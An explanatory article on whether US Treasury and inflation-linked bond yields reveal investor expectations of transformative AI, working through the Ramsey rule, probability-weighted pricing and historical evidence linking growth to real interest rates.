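# Market-based indicators of AI-driven economic change and their reliability

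## What bond prices say about the future

Some economists think government bond prices can show, at least in part, whether investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the economy. A government bond promises fixed payments over as many as thirty years, and what people will pay for it depends on how they expect to be living when the money arrives. Someone who expects to be far richer in 2046, or doubts they will be alive then, has less reason to save now and wants a higher return before lending. A US Treasury bond, which the US government issues, pays the same dollars whether or not any AI company prospers, which is part of its appeal as evidence.

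Economists have drawn different conclusions from the bond market. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview from 31 March, the University of Virginia economist Basil Halperin argued that long-term interest rates were much too ordinary for investors to be expecting an AI-driven explosion of growth in the next decade or two. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how US bonds moved when AI companies released new models, and concluded that investors may well take transformative effects seriously. Both could be right, since they measure different things and define "transformative" differently.

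### How large a change

Transformative AI usually means AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Halperin defines it as roughly a tenfold increase in economic growth, to something like 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi use the term more loosely, for AI with "a large and sustained impact on living standards", whether through consumption or through a risk to human existence. An AI that permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% might meet their definition but would fall far short of Halperin's.

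An increase in annual growth from 2% to 3% would be a welcome but modest productivity gain. An economy growing at 2% doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 3% doubles in a little over 23. The faster economy is 10% larger than the slower one after ten years and about a third larger after thirty. Growth of 30% a year would be explosive, and nothing in the economic record resembles it. At that rate, an economy doubles every two years and eight months and is nearly fourteen times its starting size after a decade.

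Bond prices are far better for detecting expectations of explosive growth than of modest gains. Halperin says that even 5% growth, which he thinks would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates, because rates have moved by several percentage points in recent years for other reasons. Investors could therefore still expect AI to matter a good deal even if bond prices show no sign of 30% growth.

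### From a price to a yield

Take the simplest possible bond, one that pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then. If it sells today for $61.39, the buyer earns 5% a year, because $61.39 growing at 5% for ten years comes to $100. That 5% is the bond's yield. If the price drops to $55.84, the same $100 gives the new buyer 6% a year. Price and yield always move in opposite directions, and for this kind of bond the formula is

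yield = (100 ÷ price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.

Most bonds also pay interest, called the coupon, every six months. Their yield is the single annual rate at which all the payments, discounted to today, add up to the price. The yield still falls when the price rises. On 25 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026), the ten-year yield fell by 5.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the price of the bond rose by about 44 cents for every $100 the government will repay.

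A bond's maturity is the time left until its last payment. When yields change, the prices of long-maturity bonds move more. If the yield rises from 5% to 6%, the ten-year bond in the example loses 9% of its value, while a thirty-year bond of the same kind loses 25%.

The "ten-year yield" in the news is read from a fitted curve. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), officials fit the curve to mid-afternoon price quotations for the most recently auctioned securities and take the yield at the ten-year point, even if no bond has exactly ten years to run. The quotations are offers to buy, not completed trades. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a little when a study's whole finding is a few basis points.

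A nominal yield is measured in money and doesn't show how much that money will buy. The Treasury therefore also sells inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. Lange (2026) explains how they work in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. The principal, the sum the Treasury owes at the end, follows the consumer price index. That index rose 3.8% between January and October 2026, from 325.252 to 337.511, which would turn a principal of $1,000 into about $1,038. The coupon rate is fixed, but the Treasury pays it on the adjusted principal, so the payments grow too. Someone who buys a TIPS and holds it to maturity earns the real yield, the annual return after inflation.

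On 3 December 2026 the ordinary ten-year note yielded 5.08% and the ten-year TIPS 2.95%. The gap of 2.13 percentage points is called breakeven inflation, because the TIPS will return more than the ordinary note if inflation averages above that rate over the decade. Lange treats the gap as the inflation rate that investors expect, which is roughly right. But the gap also includes a premium for the risk of inflation surprises, and it shrinks when TIPS become hard to sell, since buyers then want a higher real yield. Consumer prices rose 4.1% in the year to October 2026, so either investors expect inflation to fall a long way, or one of those distortions is affecting the gap, or both.

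Lending for thirty years has to be worth the same as lending for ten and then for another twenty. The ten-year and thirty-year yields therefore imply an interest rate for the last twenty years, called a forward rate. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) gives the thirty-year yield on 23 November 2026 as 5.295%, and the ten-year yield that day was about 4.92%. If each is treated as a bond with a single payment, the forward rate for the twenty years from 2036 is about 5.5%. Investors who expected nothing unusual before 2036 and explosive growth afterwards would push up that forward rate but leave the ten-year yield roughly unchanged, so a low ten-year yield is not evidence against an AI boom in the 2040s.

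### The parts of a yield

Economists usually think of a long nominal yield as a sum:

nominal yield = expected real short-term rates + expected inflation + term premium + compensation for default − discount for safety and liquidity.

Beliefs about growth should show up mostly in expected real short-term rates, averaged over the life of the bond. These rates are closely related to the natural rate, or r-star, which is the real interest rate at which the economy is in balance with stable inflation. If the central bank does its job, real short-term rates should average close to the natural rate over a long enough period. Halperin calls growth a very prominent determinant of r-star, though one of many.

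The term premium is the extra return investors require for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. It can be negative when investors value long bonds as insurance against bad times. Compensation for default, which covers the chance that the government fails to pay in full, raises yields. But investors accept a lower yield on Treasuries than on otherwise similar bonds because Treasuries are easy to sell and widely accepted as collateral.

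We can observe a bond's total yield but not its components. In a hypothetical example, if investors expect real short-term rates of 2.4% and inflation of 2.3%, the term premium is 0.5 points, and the discount for safety outweighs default risk by 0.12 points, the yield is 5.08%. The yield is also 5.08% if investors expect real short-term rates of only 1.2% and want a term premium of 1.7 points, with the other figures unchanged. The same yield can therefore come from investors who expect a vigorous economy or from investors who are nervous about lending to the government for a long time. Economists estimate these components using surveys of forecasters and statistical models of how yields at different maturities move together, and the results depend on the survey and the model.

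Using TIPS yields removes expected inflation but leaves every other influence on the yield. In FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), the inflation-indexed series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, the ten-year real yield rises from 1.85% in September 2008 to 2.89% in November, the highest monthly average between 2003 and 2024. The financial system was close to collapse, and investors were selling whatever might be hard to sell later, including TIPS. An economist who treated the real yield as a simple measure of expected growth would have wrongly concluded that investors expected a boom.

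### Levels, changes and correlations

The most direct way to infer investors' beliefs from a yield is to compare its level with the level those beliefs would imply. Halperin does this with the thirty-year real yield, which was 2.75% on the morning of his interview. He described that as the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. Growth of 30% would imply a much higher yield under the Ramsey rule, the formula linking the real interest rate to impatience, expected consumption growth and the risk of not being alive to consume. The weakness of this method is that the level also reflects everything else that affects yields. Long-term rates have risen by three or four percentage points since the depths of the COVID recession, and Halperin himself attributes this mostly to central banks fighting inflation. A yield's level can therefore rule out only beliefs whose effect would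 be too large for other factors to plausibly hide, and it is a poor guide to beliefs with smaller effects.

Another approach uses changes in the yield when news arrives, rather than its level. This is an event study, which compares price changes around chosen dates with changes at other times. Andrews and Farboodi explain why bonds are useful for this. The price of any asset depends on what it will pay and on the stochastic discount factor, which is roughly the value investors place today on an extra unit of consumption at some future date. News about AI can move a share price by changing either one. A safe bond's payment is fixed, so if its price moves, the discount factor has changed. Averaging over many AI releases should remove the effects of other events, as long as no other important news regularly arrives on the same dates.

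Changes in bond yields around AI model releases can show that investors revised their beliefs, but not what they believed beforehand. Investors could revise sharply and still regard explosive growth as very unlikely. Outsiders had access to some models before release, so prices may have reflected part of the news early. A new model can also be bad news about AI if it is impressive but less so than people had hoped. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The explanations they list range from lower expected growth to safer government debt, and the latter is fully compatible with higher expected growth. It also undermines the assumption that a bond's payment is fixed, because if investors put any weight on default, AI news can change the expected payment.

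A forecaster can also do without most of the theory by collecting past real yields and the growth that followed, estimating the average relation, and applying it to today's yield. This approach depends on whether the past relation exists and whether it will last. Studies disagree on whether it exists. Andrews and Farboodi cite recent work by Trevor Chow, Halperin and Zachary Mazlish in which medium-term real rates rise with growth across countries. They also cite several earlier studies, mostly with shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, in which the relation is weak or negative.

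Whether the correlation between expected growth and bond yields lasts depends a good deal on policy. A central bank's or government's reaction function is the regular way it changes policy when the economy changes. One central bank might raise its short-term rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, while another might hold rates down to keep government borrowing cheap. The same expected growth would then go with quite different yields. A regime is a period in which such policy rules and the main economic relations stay roughly the same, and a correlation estimated in one regime can be useless in the next. The ten-year nominal Treasury yield averaged 13.92% in 1981 and 0.89% in 2020, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), so it would be risky to apply a rule fitted to the years around 1981 to the years around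 2020. Applying a rule from either period to a world of 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

### Where yields stand

| US Treasury yield | Latest | Highest average since 2000 | Lowest average since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year nominal | 5.08% (3 December 2026) | 6.03% (2000) | 0.89% (2020) |
| 30-year nominal | 5.295% (23 November 2026) | 5.94% (2000) | 1.56% (2020) |
| 10-year real (from 2003) | 2.95% (3 December 2026) | 2.89% (November 2008) | −1.07% (August 2021) |
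| 30-year real (from 2010) | 2.73% (average for May 2026) | 2.73% (May 2026) | −0.44% (November 2021) |

The past nominal yields are annual averages, and those for the thirty-year bond come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The past real yields are monthly averages, and the thirty-year ones come from FRED's inflation-indexed series. Comparing these averages with a single day's yield needs some care, because yields on some days were above the average. The ten-year real yield of 2.95%, for example, is above the November 2008 average but may not be above every daily yield that month.

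The real yields also have a short history. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Interest Rate Statistics*, the official series began in January 2004 with one year of earlier data, and the Treasury added a thirty-year real rate only in 2010. The series therefore omits the late 1990s, the closest recent example of a technology boom with fast growth.

Nominal yields are now higher than in most of the past quarter-century. The ten-year yield rose from 3.961% on 27 February 2026 to 5.310% on 5 October, and the thirty-year yield rose from 4.632% to 5.664% over the same period. In late September, Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in the ten-year yield since February had come through real yields, so higher expected inflation is not the main cause. The monthly average of FRED's inflation-indexed ten-year series rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October, and the thirty-year real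 yield has very probably risen since May too. Borrowing to build data centres is one of several possible causes.

Yields also move a lot from week to week. Between 25 November and 3 December, the ten-year nominal yield rose by more than 20 basis points, though the exact figure varies slightly between data providers. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI releases by an average of a little over ten basis points at the most affected maturities. They needed 30 releases to look for a change that small amid the usual movements.

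## The argument that low interest rates mean advanced AI is far off

In January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about interest rates and AI. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less and real interest rates would be high, but rates at the time were low. In a September 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin recalled that the essay came out of a debate with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected transformative AI soon and has since started a hedge fund that trades on that view.

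The essay became an academic paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which was revised in 2026. The central claim remains. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, summarise the latest version as arguing that rapid growth and existential risk would both raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing, which is people's preference for spreading their consumption fairly evenly over time.

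### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Transformative AI would bring either explosive growth of more than 30% a year or human extinction.
2. If people expect either outcome within the life of a bond, the long-term real interest rate rises.
3. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds track that rate closely enough for such a large rise to show.
4. Investors have priced what is publicly known about AI.
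5. Those yields are not high.

If all five premises are true, transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in the next thirty to fifty years, the longest period that the bonds cover. Chow and his co-authors treat the theory as secure but leave the fourth premise open, so they conclude that either advanced AI is a long way off or investors are badly underestimating it and bonds are mispriced. They lean towards the first conclusion because they think it is reasonable to start by assuming that markets are efficient. They estimate that, if bonds are mispriced, investors could make about $1 trillion on US Treasuries alone by betting on higher rates. This assumes that yields on bonds with maturities of more than ten years should have been three percentage points higher.

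Someone who doubts one of the first three premises can accept both that advanced AI is close and that bonds are correctly priced. The authors call the argument the best outside evidence on when advanced AI will arrive, but "only one model among a mixture of models" that a forecaster should consider.

The fifth premise looked very safe when the argument was made. The thirty-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, the UK government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity will lose about 70% of the purchasing power they invested. Someone who expected to be either extremely rich or dead by 2050 would be unlikely to accept those terms.

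### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The second premise rests on the Ramsey rule, and it helps to see where the rule comes from. Suppose a household can consume one more unit of goods today, or lend it for a year at the real interest rate r and consume 1 + r units then. If lending looked better, the household would lend more, and if consuming looked better it would lend less. It stops adjusting when the two are worth the same:

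value of a unit today = (1 + r) × patience × chance of survival × expected value of a unit next year.

Economists call this the Euler equation. The patience term is slightly below one because most people would rather have things sooner. The equation also includes the chance of survival because people can use the goods only if they are still alive.

An extra unit of consumption is worth less to a household that already consumes more. An extra $1,000 matters far more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $1 million. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to consumption raised to a fixed power, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they place on an extra unit, and if γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. A high γ therefore describes people who strongly dislike uneven consumption.

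Now suppose everyone knows that consumption will grow at a rate g. A unit next year is then worth (1 + g)^−γ as much as a unit today, and the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + g)^γ ÷ (patience × chance of survival).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With all rates compounded continuously, the result is exact:

r = impatience + annual extinction risk + γ × g.

When growth is uncertain there is one more term. If growth follows a bell-shaped distribution, the rule is

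r = impatience + annual extinction risk + γ × expected growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth.

The last term is negative because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps. People who are less sure about the future therefore save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. In ordinary times the term is tiny. If γ is 1 and growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, the term lowers the real rate by 0.02 points, compared with half a point if growth typically differs by ten.

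With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, no extinction risk and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the real rate rises to 31%. The essay gives the same two figures. Real rates in its data had never gone above 5%.

The second figure depends heavily on γ. (This coefficient appears as σ in the essay, but Chow and colleagues use σ in the paper for its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, so the two formulas look different but agree.) According to the paper, economists usually set the elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. Growth of 30% would then imply a real rate between 16% and 151%. The 151% figure should not be taken as a forecast, but even 16% is more than three times the highest real rate in the paper's data.

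The derivation describes savers, but companies that expect AI to be very profitable want to borrow and invest more, which pushes rates up too. Halperin treats this as a complement to the explanation based on saving, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Why growth and extinction push the same way

People are less willing to lend if they expect either great economic growth or human extinction. A payment in 2050 is worth little to someone who will already have everything they want by then, and worth nothing if no one is alive to spend it. In both cases people want to consume more now, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract savings.

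Chow and colleagues give an example of the extinction case. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income won't change. At a real interest rate of zero, you would want to borrow, because for every $10 you borrowed you would repay only $5 on average. You would keep wanting to borrow until the rate reached 100%. Wanting to leave money to your children doesn't change this, since they would die too.

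The appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same inference, on the grounds that interest rates would be high whether AI turned out well or badly. The main appeal of bonds as a signal is that investors' growing fear of extinction and growing hope for growth would both raise real bond yields, whereas they can move share prices in opposite directions.

The paper's literature review found essentially nothing on how real interest rates respond to existential risk, so the paper relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy became available in Malawi and people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest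 less when they expect shorter lives, but they don't show how a market interest rate would respond if everyone's expectations changed at once.

A catastrophe that leaves survivors affects interest rates differently from extinction. If people think AI might leave them alive but much poorer, they will want to own safe bonds, and yields should fall. Proponents of the argument accept that the risk of such disasters probably lowers real rates. Their first premise therefore excludes some of the outcomes that people fear most, such as a severe AI-assisted war or a long economic collapse.

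### When explosive growth is only a possibility

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes that explosive growth starts now and that everyone is certain of it. Few people believe that, so a more useful calculation assumes that the growth starts later and is uncertain.

With impatience at 1%, normal growth at 2% and γ at 1, the thirty-year real yield is 3% without AI. If growth were certain to jump to 30% in ten years and stay there, average growth over the thirty years would be (10 × 2% + 20 × 30%) ÷ 30, or about 20.7%. The thirty-year real yield would then be about 21.7%, high enough to be obvious in market data.

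If the chance of the jump is only 20%, expected average growth is still about 5.7%. Putting that figure into the simple Ramsey rule gives a yield of 6.7%, but the correct yield is only about 3.7%.

A bond that pays $100 of today's purchasing power in thirty years is worth $40.66 today in a world without AI. If explosive growth is certain, it is worth 15 cents, because the holder will be so rich by then that another $100 will hardly matter. An investor who gives explosive growth a 20% chance values the bond at 80% of $40.66 plus 20% of 15 cents, which is $32.56. At that price it yields about 3.7% a year.

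| Chance of the AI scenario | Price today of $100 in 30 years (growth) | 30-year real yield if AI brings 30% growth from year 10 | 30-year real yield if AI brings extinction at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 80% | $8.25 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 95% | $2.18 | 12.8% | 13.0% |
| 99% | $0.56 | 17.3% | 18.4% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% | no finite yield |

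The bond is worth almost nothing to investors in the AI scenario, so a 20% chance of that scenario can take at most 20% off the price. Spread over thirty years, a 20% discount comes to only about three quarters of a percentage point a year. In general, a probability p can add no more than

−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

to the yield, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 0.74 points for a 20% chance, 2.31 for a 50% chance and 5.36 for an 80% chance. Making the boom even bigger wouldn't help, because a bond can't be worth less than nothing.

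Raising the probability of explosive growth from zero to 50% adds 2.3 percentage points to the yield, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 4.4. Low yields are therefore much better evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth than against a one-in-five chance of it.

The value of γ matters a lot when growth is certain but hardly matters when the probability of growth is modest. A 20% chance of explosive growth adds 0.74 points if γ is 1 and 0.69 points if γ is 0.5. The difference is small because the bond is nearly worthless in the AI scenario with either value.

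Chow and colleagues recognize that the simple rule breaks down here. They note that under uncertainty investors weight each possible future by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it, which gives explosive growth very little weight. Adding a variance term to the rule doesn't fix the problem. In the 20% case, it gives a yield of about −1.6%, because a bell-shaped distribution this wide includes a substantial chance of economic collapse as well as a boom. The only safe method is to price the bond in each scenario and average the prices.

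Shorter bonds are a more sensitive test of whether investors expect advanced AI very soon, because the discount in their price is spread over fewer years. If investors saw an even chance that 30% growth would begin in five years, the ten-year real yield would rise by about 4.7 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the thirty-year yield would.

### The authors' own estimates

The essay also contains a model with uncertainty, whose results at first appear much stronger. Without AI, the model's real yield is 2.8%. Adding a yearly chance of transformative AI raises the thirty-year real yield to 5.9%. That chance, based on a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. In the model, AI's arrival brings a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%.

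The probability of extinction has little effect on the yield, which is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. A small difference is expected if the bond is nearly worthless in both cases. Timing matters far more. In their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 adds 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2027 adds 13. Based on these figures, they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

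An even chance adds 13 points here, but only 2.3 in the table above, because here it covers the first five years rather than all thirty. The model assumes that if AI hasn't arrived by 2027, it remains just as likely to arrive in each later year, so a 50% chance over five years becomes a 98% chance over thirty. The following table converts each of their forecasts into a thirty-year probability and applies the formula for the largest possible rise.

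| Forecast in the essay | Approximate chance within 30 years | Largest possible rise | Rise in the authors' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's forecast (about 45% by 2043) | 63% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |

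The model's results are all slightly below the maximum, so the two calculations agree. But the 13-point figure applies only to someone who thinks AI is almost certain to arrive by the early 2050s. Someone who thought in 2023 that the current approach had a 50% chance of working by 2027, and would otherwise fail for a generation, should have expected the thirty-year yield to rise by only about 2.3 points. That person could have been extremely optimistic about timing without disagreeing much with the bond market.

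In the paper's test of possible stagnation, which assumes a 20% chance of growth falling to zero by 2053, Cotra's forecast adds 2.1 percentage points to interest rates instead of 3.1. A worse setback could cancel the increase entirely. Suppose investors in the simpler example see, besides the 20% chance of explosive growth, a 20% chance that AI leaves people half as rich in thirty years as they would otherwise have been. A bond is worth twice as much as normal to people with half the consumption, and this gain offsets the bond's loss of value under explosive growth. The thirty-year yield would then stay at 3%, even though investors saw a 40% chance of AI drastically changing the economy.

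### Growth that leaves people wanting more

The link between growth and interest rates depends on extra consumption becoming less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues say the link holds across the main families of economic models, including models where people can't insure against losing their income and models with overlapping generations, but they also describe cases where it fails.

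New goods are probably the most important of these. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same food, clothes and cars, people would soon have enough. But if AI made it possible to buy an extra thirty years of healthy life at a high price, a rich person in 2050 might want another dollar as much as a poorer person does today, and would have good reason to save beforehand. The paper cites work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of extra consumption high even as consumption grows without limit. Expected growth would then leave the real rate unchanged.

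*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection. One commenter there gave an assessment that seems right to me. The objection does mean that investors' beliefs about AI can't be inferred directly from interest rates, and the original argument now includes it as a caveat. But most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would probably also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them, so low rates are still some evidence that few investors expect this soon.

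People may also care mainly about how they compare with others. If everyone's consumption rises tenfold and nobody's relative position changes, an extra dollar could be worth as much as before, so expected growth again wouldn't raise the real rate. The paper calls this an extreme case and says rates would still rise if people cared even partly about consumption itself.

Neither exception affects the argument about extinction, because people would not be alive to benefit from new goods or social status. The theory is therefore more secure for extinction than for growth, although the evidence from past interest rates is almost entirely about growth.

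The paper also discusses households that don't think ahead. Interest rates won't move if nobody foresees explosive growth or extinction, but they can still respond when households are short-sighted, as long as the investors who trade bonds are not. Whether those investors have thought seriously about AI is a question about market efficiency, not about the Ramsey rule.

Inequality is a harder problem for the argument, because if only a small elite in Silicon Valley becomes rich, everyone else still has reason to save. The essay replies that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the elite's wish to spend early would largely determine the rate. It also argues that the whole economy could not grow by 30% without widespread benefits. The reply about wealth is convincing only if the people who expect to gain are also the ones whose trading sets the price of safe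 bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss models in which these are different people and good news about AI lowers yields.

By contrast, the speed of the transition matters less. The logic depends on how much people will be consuming when the bond pays out, so the authors say it is the same whether growth builds gradually before advanced AI arrives or leaps afterwards.

### What a 2.75% yield can rule out

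The authors don't claim to detect an ordinary boom. The example above shows why even the 5% growth that Halperin mentioned would be hard to see in interest rates. If everyone were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 5% in ten years' time, the thirty-year real yield would rise by two points. If they gave it a 20% chance, the yield would rise by only 0.3 points. A 45% chance of explosive growth would also raise the yield by about two points, so even an economist who knew that AI had caused such a rise couldn't tell which belief was behind it.

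Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he doubts models of the economy and financial markets can predict interest rates well in general, so he looks only for giant changes. He therefore took the 2.75% yield of March 2026 to rule out strong confidence in 30% growth within a short period, but not a smaller, lasting gain or a dramatic acceleration further in the future.

Translating 2.75% into a probability requires an estimate of what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The paper's model isn't accurate enough to supply that estimate. It gave a yield of 2.8% for a world without AI when the actual yield was 1.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the model's simplicity and to missing factors such as precautionary saving, and therefore asks readers to look at how much AI would add to the yield rather than at the predicted level. That is sensible, but anyone inferring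 beliefs from today's yield still needs an estimate of the yield without AI.

Halperin thinks the rise in real rates since the pandemic probably came from central banks fighting inflation, not from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and they call the cause a puzzle after finding that AI news doesn't account for it. If AI did explain the whole rise from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75%, investors in the simple example would have gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 29% chance of arriving within thirty years.

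If the yield would have been 2% without AI, a yield of 2.75% implies that investors give explosive growth or extinction a 20% chance. If it would have been 1%, the implied chance is about 41%. Both no-AI yields are within the range of the past fifteen years. If investors were 95% sure of explosive growth from year ten, the thirty-year real yield without AI would have to be about −7%, far below anything in the US record.

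## Whether faster growth has raised real interest rates in the past

If the Ramsey rule is right, real interest rates should have been higher when and where people expected faster growth. Chow and colleagues find this pattern in data from the past few decades. Economists who look back a century or more mostly find a weak link, and over seven centuries the correlation is negative.

### Growth forecasts and bond yields

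The most direct test is to compare bond yields with the growth people expected at the time. Chow and colleagues use Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, which provide ten-year growth and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They measure the ten-year real rate as the yield on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries, and as the yield on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation for the wider group. In both cases, they subtract an estimate of default risk based on what investors pay to insure against default.

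The table gives the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, that went with one extra point of expected annual GDP growth.

| What is compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Observations | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 418 | 0.19 | 2,036 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 389 | 0.42 | 1,945 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 293 | 0.33 | 1,546 |
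| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 183 | 0.89 | 1,009 |

All eight figures are positive and statistically significant. So are the matching figures for expected consumption growth, though one is only barely significant. The paper treats the estimates from changes as more reliable than those from levels, because errors in measuring default risk distort levels more. The estimates from changes average 0.53. This number is γ in the Ramsey rule, so yields responded to growth forecasts about half as strongly as in the earlier examples, where γ was 1.

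However, changes in growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The authors accept that "much else seems to be contributing".

The estimates also depend on some choices about the data. Chow and colleagues say their results require some adjustment for default risk but don't depend on the exact method. They drop cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three points, because their measures are unreliable in a crisis. Keeping those cases leaves the signs unchanged and most of the results significant. But because the main estimates exclude them, they are based on small changes in expected growth, which is a limitation when the theory is about a very large change.

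None of this shows that growth forecasts caused the changes in yields. A recession scare, for example, could lower both. The 2023 version of the paper has a heading for a planned test that would address this by using announcements of new patents as a source of growth news unrelated to other events, but it includes no results.

The forecasts may also be biased. In later work with the same kind of survey data, Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, found that forecasters overreact more when they look further ahead. If bond investors overreact less than forecasters, the table understates how strongly yields respond to what investors believe. If investors overreact too, yields may reflect their beliefs accurately and still be poor forecasts of growth.

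Some better evidence on causation comes from how yields react to new statistics. *Macroeconomic news and real interest rates* compares the ten-year TIPS yield with surprises in nearly three dozen kinds of US economic announcement. The yield rose when productivity growth was higher than expected. Slow changes such as ageing can't explain a reaction to one announcement, though investors may have been responding partly to what they expected the central bank to do next.

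### Yields and the growth that followed

Chow and colleagues also plot the real yield on the last trading day of each year against actual average GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields generally came before faster growth. The data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US.

The paper has less independent evidence than its number of observations suggests, because the growth periods overlap. For example, the paper pairs the yield at the end of 2000 with growth from 2001 to 2010, and the yield at the end of 2001 with growth from 2002 to 2011, so the two periods share nine of their ten years. Data up to 2022 give about 80 ten-year comparisons across the four countries, but at most ten that don't overlap within a country. At the 20-year horizon, the paper has yields only for the US and the UK, and each has enough data for only one non-overlapping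 period. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together.

Chow and colleagues point out these problems and call the evidence suggestive. They also mention that real yields fell almost everywhere over these decades while growth slowed, populations aged and capital moved more freely between countries. With so few separate periods, a plot of yields against growth can't show which of these changes affected yields. The survey regressions are more useful because a country's age structure hardly changes in six months.

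### Longer histories

James Hamilton and three co-authors looked at a much longer period and found little sign that growth drives real rates. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), a blog post on their study, compares average growth with the average real rate in each of the last seven US business cycles and finds a negative correlation. Seven data points are too few to establish a negative relation, but a strong positive one would probably have shown up.

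The most thorough study of US data is *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018). It tests more than 30 variables that economists have proposed as causes of changes in real rates, mostly with annual data from 1890 to 2016. To remove the business cycle, it uses ten-year averages and a statistical filter that keeps only slow movements. The two methods gave similar answers.

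Over the whole period, GDP growth per person had almost no relation to the real rate, but from 1950 to 2016 the relation was positive, as the theory predicts. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, was negatively correlated with the real rate in both periods and under every method tested. Growth in hours worked had a strong positive correlation with the real rate in both periods.

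This makes it harder to use past growth as a guide to AI, because people usually expect AI to raise productivity, not the hours humans work. A large population of AI workers might still affect the economy much as a growing labour force does, by making machines and buildings scarcer relative to the workers who use them, but the historical data can't show whether it would.

Lunsford and West have a small sample too. Their 127 years of data contain only 12 separate decades, so they call a correlation significant if its 68% confidence interval excludes zero, a much weaker standard than the usual 95%.

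*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311-2021* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) collects interest rates on long-term debt, with an average maturity of about 13 years, in what are now rich countries. Real rates fell gradually over seven centuries, while growth was much faster at the end than at the beginning, so the two are negatively correlated. The paper describes the late twentieth century, when rates and growth moved together, as the exception.

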